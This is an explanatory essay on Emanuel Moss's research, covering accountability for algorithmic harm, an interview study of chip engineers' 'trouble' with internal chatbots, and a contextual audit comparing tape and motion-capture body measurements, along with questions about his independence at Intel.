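Most impact assessments take place before a system has harmed anyone. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Moss and colleagues (2022) asked why it is so difficult to hold anyone responsible after harm occurs. A. Feder Cooper and Moss contributed equally to the paper, which they wrote with Benjamin Laufer and Helen Nissenbaum, the faculty director of the Digital Life Initiative. The paper updates Nissenbaum's 1996 paper on four barriers to accountability for computer systems.

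She called one of them "many hands". In the supermarket example, one company might supply the data, another might train the model, and a manager might choose the score an applicant needs to get an interview. Each can blame the others when a qualified person gets rejected. Another, "bugs", is the excuse that all software has errors, which makes a careless mistake sound unavoidable.

The "computer as scapegoat" appears when a manager tells an applicant that the system made the decision, as though nobody had chosen to use it. "Ownership without liability" means that a company can own and profit from software while refusing responsibility for what the software does, often through terms of service that customers accept with a click.

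Nissenbaum originally argued that people are to blame for a harm only if they helped cause it and did something wrong. Cooper and colleagues argue that machine learning makes both harder to establish. In ordinary software, an investigator can sometimes find the faulty instruction and ask who wrote it. A trained model may have no single instruction that explains a rejection, and even a well-made model will get some cases wrong.

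They combine this account of blame with Bovens's definition to ask four questions about a harmful system: who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. Someone who caused harm through a faulty action should usually have to answer for it, and the people harmed should usually be part of the forum. But others can be accountable too. A company director may have to answer for an engineer's mistake because the director has the authority to explain it or the money to pay for it. Journalists, regulators and advocacy groups can ask questions on behalf of people who can't easily do so themselves.

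Part of their solution comes from research on robustness, which tests whether a model behaves as expected in ordinary, unusual and hostile conditions. Developers first have to define what they expect. If the supermarket's supplier promised to reject no more than 5 per cent of qualified applicants but rejected 15 per cent, it could no longer dismiss the difference as an ordinary bug. The supplier could still protect itself by promising very little, so someone else would need to decide what level of error is acceptable.

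In 2023 Moss published *Trust Is Not Enough*, an article he wrote alone for *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of a professional association for computer scientists. The article continued his work on accountability, this time in connection with accuracy, error and randomness.

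## What does an anthropologist do at Intel Labs?

Moss calls himself a senior research scientist on his website. His author page at Public Books lists his subjects as responsible AI, chip design and how people work with AI. He probably joined Intel Labs between June 2022, when a paper listed him at Cornell Tech, and June 2025, when he published a study as an Intel Labs researcher.

He already knew at least one of his colleagues, Elizabeth Anne Watkins, who had written the 2021 conference paper on impact assessment with him and Metcalf. She and Dawn Nafus, another anthropologist at Intel Labs, are among his co-authors on the 2025 study.

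*Context and Symmetry in Auditing* (Harvey, Moss and colleagues, 2026) lists Moss at both Intel and the University of Virginia, so he still had both affiliations in August 2026. The university's School of Data Science says, without giving dates, that he is on the council of the Computing Community Consortium, which helps American computer scientists set directions for research.

He is also a member of the AI Safety Institute Consortium, according to the same profile. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology set up the consortium so that companies, universities and other groups could help work out how to test AI. The government renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, but Moss's profiles use the consortium's original name and don't indicate how active it still is.

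### Engineers and their chatbots

A mistake in a chip's design can be extremely expensive once a factory has started making the chip. Moss, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Context*, therefore expected chip engineers to worry mainly about whether AI gave them accurate answers. They interviewed 17 engineers, ten in hardware and seven in software, at what they call a "large, multi-national IC design and manufacturing firm". (IC stands for integrated circuit, or chip.)

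All 17 participants had advanced degrees and at least a year in their jobs. The researchers picked heavy users, whose chatbots had produced more than 500,000 tokens (the pieces of text a language model processes) in the previous 30 days. Half a million tokens is roughly 375,000 English words.

The firm had adapted its chatbots from commercial GPT models and ran them on secure servers, so engineers could paste in confidential material. Some chatbots also searched company documents and added relevant passages to the engineer's question. The chatbots had been available for only about six months. Engineers used them for tasks such as summarising meetings, looking things up and writing short pieces of code.

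The paper's main term is "trouble". An engineer has trouble if they have to ask again, edit the answer or switch to another tool, or if they can explain how the answer could have suited them better. These were the most common kinds:

| Trouble | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reading tables and documents | 11 | The answer comes from the cell next to the right one |
| Generic answers | 9 | The engineer gets general steps and no solution |
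| Company language | 6 | The chatbot misreads an in-house term |
| Numbers | 6 | It converts hexadecimal to binary incorrectly |
| Hallucination | 5 | It gives a plausible answer that isn't valid |
| Tone | 4 | It reports bad news cheerfully |

Accuracy worried the engineers less than the researchers had expected, because engineers already assume that anyone's work may contain mistakes. Colleagues review code, and automated tests check whether each part behaves correctly. In chip design, this checking takes more than half of the development effort. Code from a chatbot goes through the same process as code from a colleague. Seven of the engineers commented on the tools' accuracy, and none saw accuracy as a reason to avoid them.

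They found it harder to get an answer worth checking. A general-purpose chatbot has no information about which version of a programming language a team uses, the team's preferred code style or who will read an email unless someone supplies it. Engineers told the chatbot what their job was, pasted in examples and divided the work into small parts. One said 10 to 20 lines of code usually went well, but with 100 lines the chatbot could "start going off the rails". Another asked only for separate functions, to keep control of the whole project.

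The engineer also can't see some of the context, because developers often attach hidden instructions to every question. In the paper's example, an engineer writing to a team of scientists keeps getting prose that is too simple, because the developer has secretly instructed the model to write for schoolchildren. The engineer can keep rewording the request without discovering the cause.

Moss and colleagues want developers to show users these instructions, what the chatbot retains from earlier in a conversation, and which parts of an answer are most uncertain. They also want small teams to be able to choose which documents a chatbot uses. They suggest that expert engineers help train the models. Developers usually adjust a model by asking online workers which of two answers they prefer, and few of those workers are likely to know much about chip design.

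They advise employers to write documents that software can read more easily, and to keep reviewing and testing code. They also think productivity claims should account for the effort of repairing bad answers. If a chatbot saves an hour of writing but takes 40 minutes of rewording, the gain is 20 minutes.

Eight of the engineers doubted that a novice could spot the chatbot's mistakes, so the paper recommends that employers ensure novices can still gain experience. This may be the hardest recommendation to follow, because the small tasks that experienced engineers now give to chatbots are often the ones novices learn from.

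### How far the finding goes

The claim that accuracy came second depends partly on how the researchers sorted the complaints. A chatbot that reads the wrong cell or converts a number incorrectly gives an inaccurate answer, but the researchers classed these errors as "trouble" and discussed accuracy separately. The interviews better support the narrower claim that these engineers trusted their own checks to catch mistakes.

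The study also interviewed only heavy users, which would have excluded anyone who had tried the chatbots, found too many errors and given up. Its counts are rough, too. The paper treats its figures for trouble as numbers of people, but the same coding produced 18 mentions of meeting summaries from 17 interviewees, so at least some of its figures must count remarks rather than people.

At the time of the interviews, these engineers copied code into a chat window and copied the answer back out. A coding agent can now open a project's files, run the tests and fix what fails, which removes much of the pasting and explaining.

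But agents also make it harder to do the checks that kept the engineers calm about accuracy. The interviewees mostly thought it was a bad idea to have a chatbot write a whole application, because their usual checks wouldn't work well on that much code at once. If a team now accepts thousands of lines from an agent and reviews them less carefully, accuracy could become the main worry.

### From hiring software to motion capture

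Moss's work with Mona Sloane, who runs a research lab at the University of Virginia, goes back to a 2019 comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Moss lists it under the title "AI's Social (Science) Deficit Has Consequences". Much of their later work brings social science into AI audits, which compare how a system behaves with how it should.

In 2022, Sloane, Moss and Rumman Chowdhury wrote about software that employers use to assess job applicants. They traced some of these tools to pseudoscientific and eugenicist ideas, as Harvey and colleagues recount, and drew up questions for auditors about the assumptions behind a tool.

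Suppose a program scores applicants' personalities from their faces and gives men and women the same average score. An audit that checked only for unequal treatment would pass it, even if nobody can read personality from a face. An auditor using the 2022 questions would first ask what the program claims to measure and why anyone believes it can. A separate group that included Sloane extended these questions, audited real tools for predicting personality, and found that a résumé's format could influence the result.

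Moss and Sloane then studied motion capture, which records a moving body and calculates the position of its skeleton. Game developers use it to animate characters, and similar systems monitor workers' safety, guide physical therapy and identify people by how they walk.

In *The Cadaver in the Machine* (2024), Emma Harvey, Moss, Sloane and two other researchers found that developers had largely built these systems on data from a small number of thin, male corpses. Early researchers cut up dead bodies to measure their parts, or put pins into the bones of living people. Later researchers mostly tested each new system by comparing it with an existing one, which can preserve old mistakes. If both systems put a heavy person's hips in the same wrong place, the comparison won't reveal the error.

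Body fat is a particular problem because many motion capture systems track markers on the surface of the body, which move when the flesh underneath moves. In the early research on this error, only 5 per cent of the subjects were recorded as overweight. That gives good reason to suspect that motion capture works less well for larger people, but finding out how large the errors are required measuring people as well as studying the history of the data.

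### Auditing without a right answer

Harvey and colleagues call their approach a contextual audit. The auditors choose one use of a system and watch how people work with it before they test anything. They identify what the system records, what it infers and how it turns a person into data. Then they ask where its standard of correctness came from, what that standard assumes and whom those assumptions could harm.

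Watching how people use a tool before auditing it can change what the audit means. The paper cites a 2023 study by Pruss, who found that judges rarely used a tool for predicting whether defendants would reoffend, so an audit of its scores would have revealed little about the judges' decisions. The finding also complicates Moss's thesis about institutional power, because a score that judges ignore can't do much to control them.

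Most audits need a ground truth, meaning verifiable measurements of the world that auditors can compare with the system's outputs. But even the length of a forearm is debatable. The forearm has two bones, and nobody can measure either one directly in a living person without surgery. A tape measure gives the distance between two points on the skin, but that distance changes with the position of the arm and the amount of flesh on it.

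The auditors' solution comes from science and technology studies. David Bloor argued for symmetry, the principle that researchers should explain accepted and rejected scientific beliefs in the same way, without assuming in advance which are true. In an audit, this means treating each measurement in turn as provisionally correct and asking what would have to be wrong with the other.

Suppose a person's shoulders measure 40 centimetres wide by tape and 37 by camera. If the tape is right, the auditors should look for misplaced markers or a poor model of the skeleton. If the cameras are right, they should ask whether the person was slouching or the tape was in the wrong place. An auditor who trusted the tape from the start would investigate only the markers and the model.

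Symmetry helps uncover assumptions, but it can't show which instrument is wrong. The paper acknowledges this and notes that an audit meant to confirm a fault may still need an explicit ground truth.

### A tape measure against 24 cameras

The researchers tried the method in the summer of 2023 at New York University, on a motion capture stage that artists, museums and companies use for creative projects. They trained with the staff for a day and then spent two weeks measuring volunteers. The staff recalibrated the system when a figure on the screen looked "wonky", with a stretched neck or a twisted limb, and otherwise trusted it. They could catch obvious errors this way but would probably miss shoulders two centimetres too narrow.

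The 24 volunteers, 13 women and 11 men, were between 153 and 193 centimetres tall. The team measured each volunteer with a tape, attached 41 reflective markers to their tight suit and recorded them with 24 cameras. Twelve came back about a month later for a second session. Moss had done something similar with markers and cameras at Kaymakçı.

The team compared six measurements, including height, wingspan and the distance between the shoulders, to see whether the difference between tape and camera measurements was consistent from person to person. If the cameras measure everyone's arms as one centimetre too short, a user can add a centimetre, but if the error affects only large people, that correction will make everyone else's arm measurements too long.

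The gap between the two methods was mostly steady, and the team found no significant difference by sex or between sessions. The clearest exception was shoulder width, where the gap grew by over a centimetre for each centimetre narrower the shoulders were. Height was another exception, with a larger gap for taller people. The cameras' readings of wingspan and shoulder width were the least consistent between the two sessions.

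The shoulder result appeared in every version of the analysis, but it doesn't necessarily mean that either method is biased against narrow shoulders. The analysis compares the gap between two readings with their average. If one method is more erratic, a reading that is too high or too low by chance changes both the gap and the average, so the two can look related even when body size doesn't affect the gap. Shoulders are hard to measure with a tape, and none of the researchers was trained to do it.

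The height result is weaker. It appeared only when the analysis also included weight and body mass index (BMI), and height alone showed no significant pattern. BMI is weight divided by the square of height, so the researchers were trying to separate three closely related numbers with data from 24 people.

The lack of a difference between men and women is not very reassuring either, because the sample was small, and one male researcher measured most of the men while one female researcher measured most of the women. A difference between the two researchers could have hidden or created a difference between the sexes.

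Harvey and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the results exploratory and say that the audit tested both the system and their own skill at placing markers. They recommend more tests on people with narrow shoulders or larger bodies, especially where health or safety is at stake. Those tests would be sensible, but the study hasn't shown that motion capture discriminates against anyone. It also can't make a manufacturer respond, a power that Moss's earlier work treated as essential to accountability.

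### Can he criticise the industry from inside it?

Moss has also written about the competition to build AI in "Toward a Realpolitik for AI", an essay for Public Books. It appears with the line "Today's AI arms race demands a healthy dose of realism." Realpolitik is politics guided by practical circumstances more than ideals.

It's unclear from that line whether he thinks advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and neither the chip study nor the motion capture audit discusses this. His clearest known comment on alignment is still the one in his dissertation.

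Because Intel sells computer chips, Moss now has a potential conflict of interest when he comments on the AI race. His earlier interviews with ethics owners showed how hard it is to challenge a company from inside. It isn't clear from his public profiles how much influence Intel has over what he publishes.

*Controlling Context* offers some evidence that he can be candid. The paper places much of the responsibility for engineers' trouble on the people who design the tools, and rejects the idea that the cause is a lack of training. Its argument about productivity is also inconvenient for any company that wants its staff to use more AI.

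But all of the paper's recommendations would help a company use AI more successfully. The authors mention that workers are under growing pressure to adopt these tools but never ask whether managers should stop applying that pressure. An internal risk and compliance team reviewed the interviews and approved the privacy measures, and the authors withheld technical details of the chatbots for proprietary reasons. Both are normal in corporate research, but they make it harder for outsiders to check the work.

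The motion capture research was less closely tied to his employer. Moss did it with university researchers, New York University's ethics board approved it, and the Notre Dame–IBM Technology Ethics Lab funded it. The team was auditing another company's product, OptiTrack, and could name the system and publish its own measurements and code.

The published record suggests that Moss has limited independence, since he can criticise common industry practices and examine other companies' technology. He hasn't yet published an audit that found a serious fault in an Intel product, which would be much stronger evidence. Even then, outsiders would see only the published studies and couldn't know about any that Intel had stopped.
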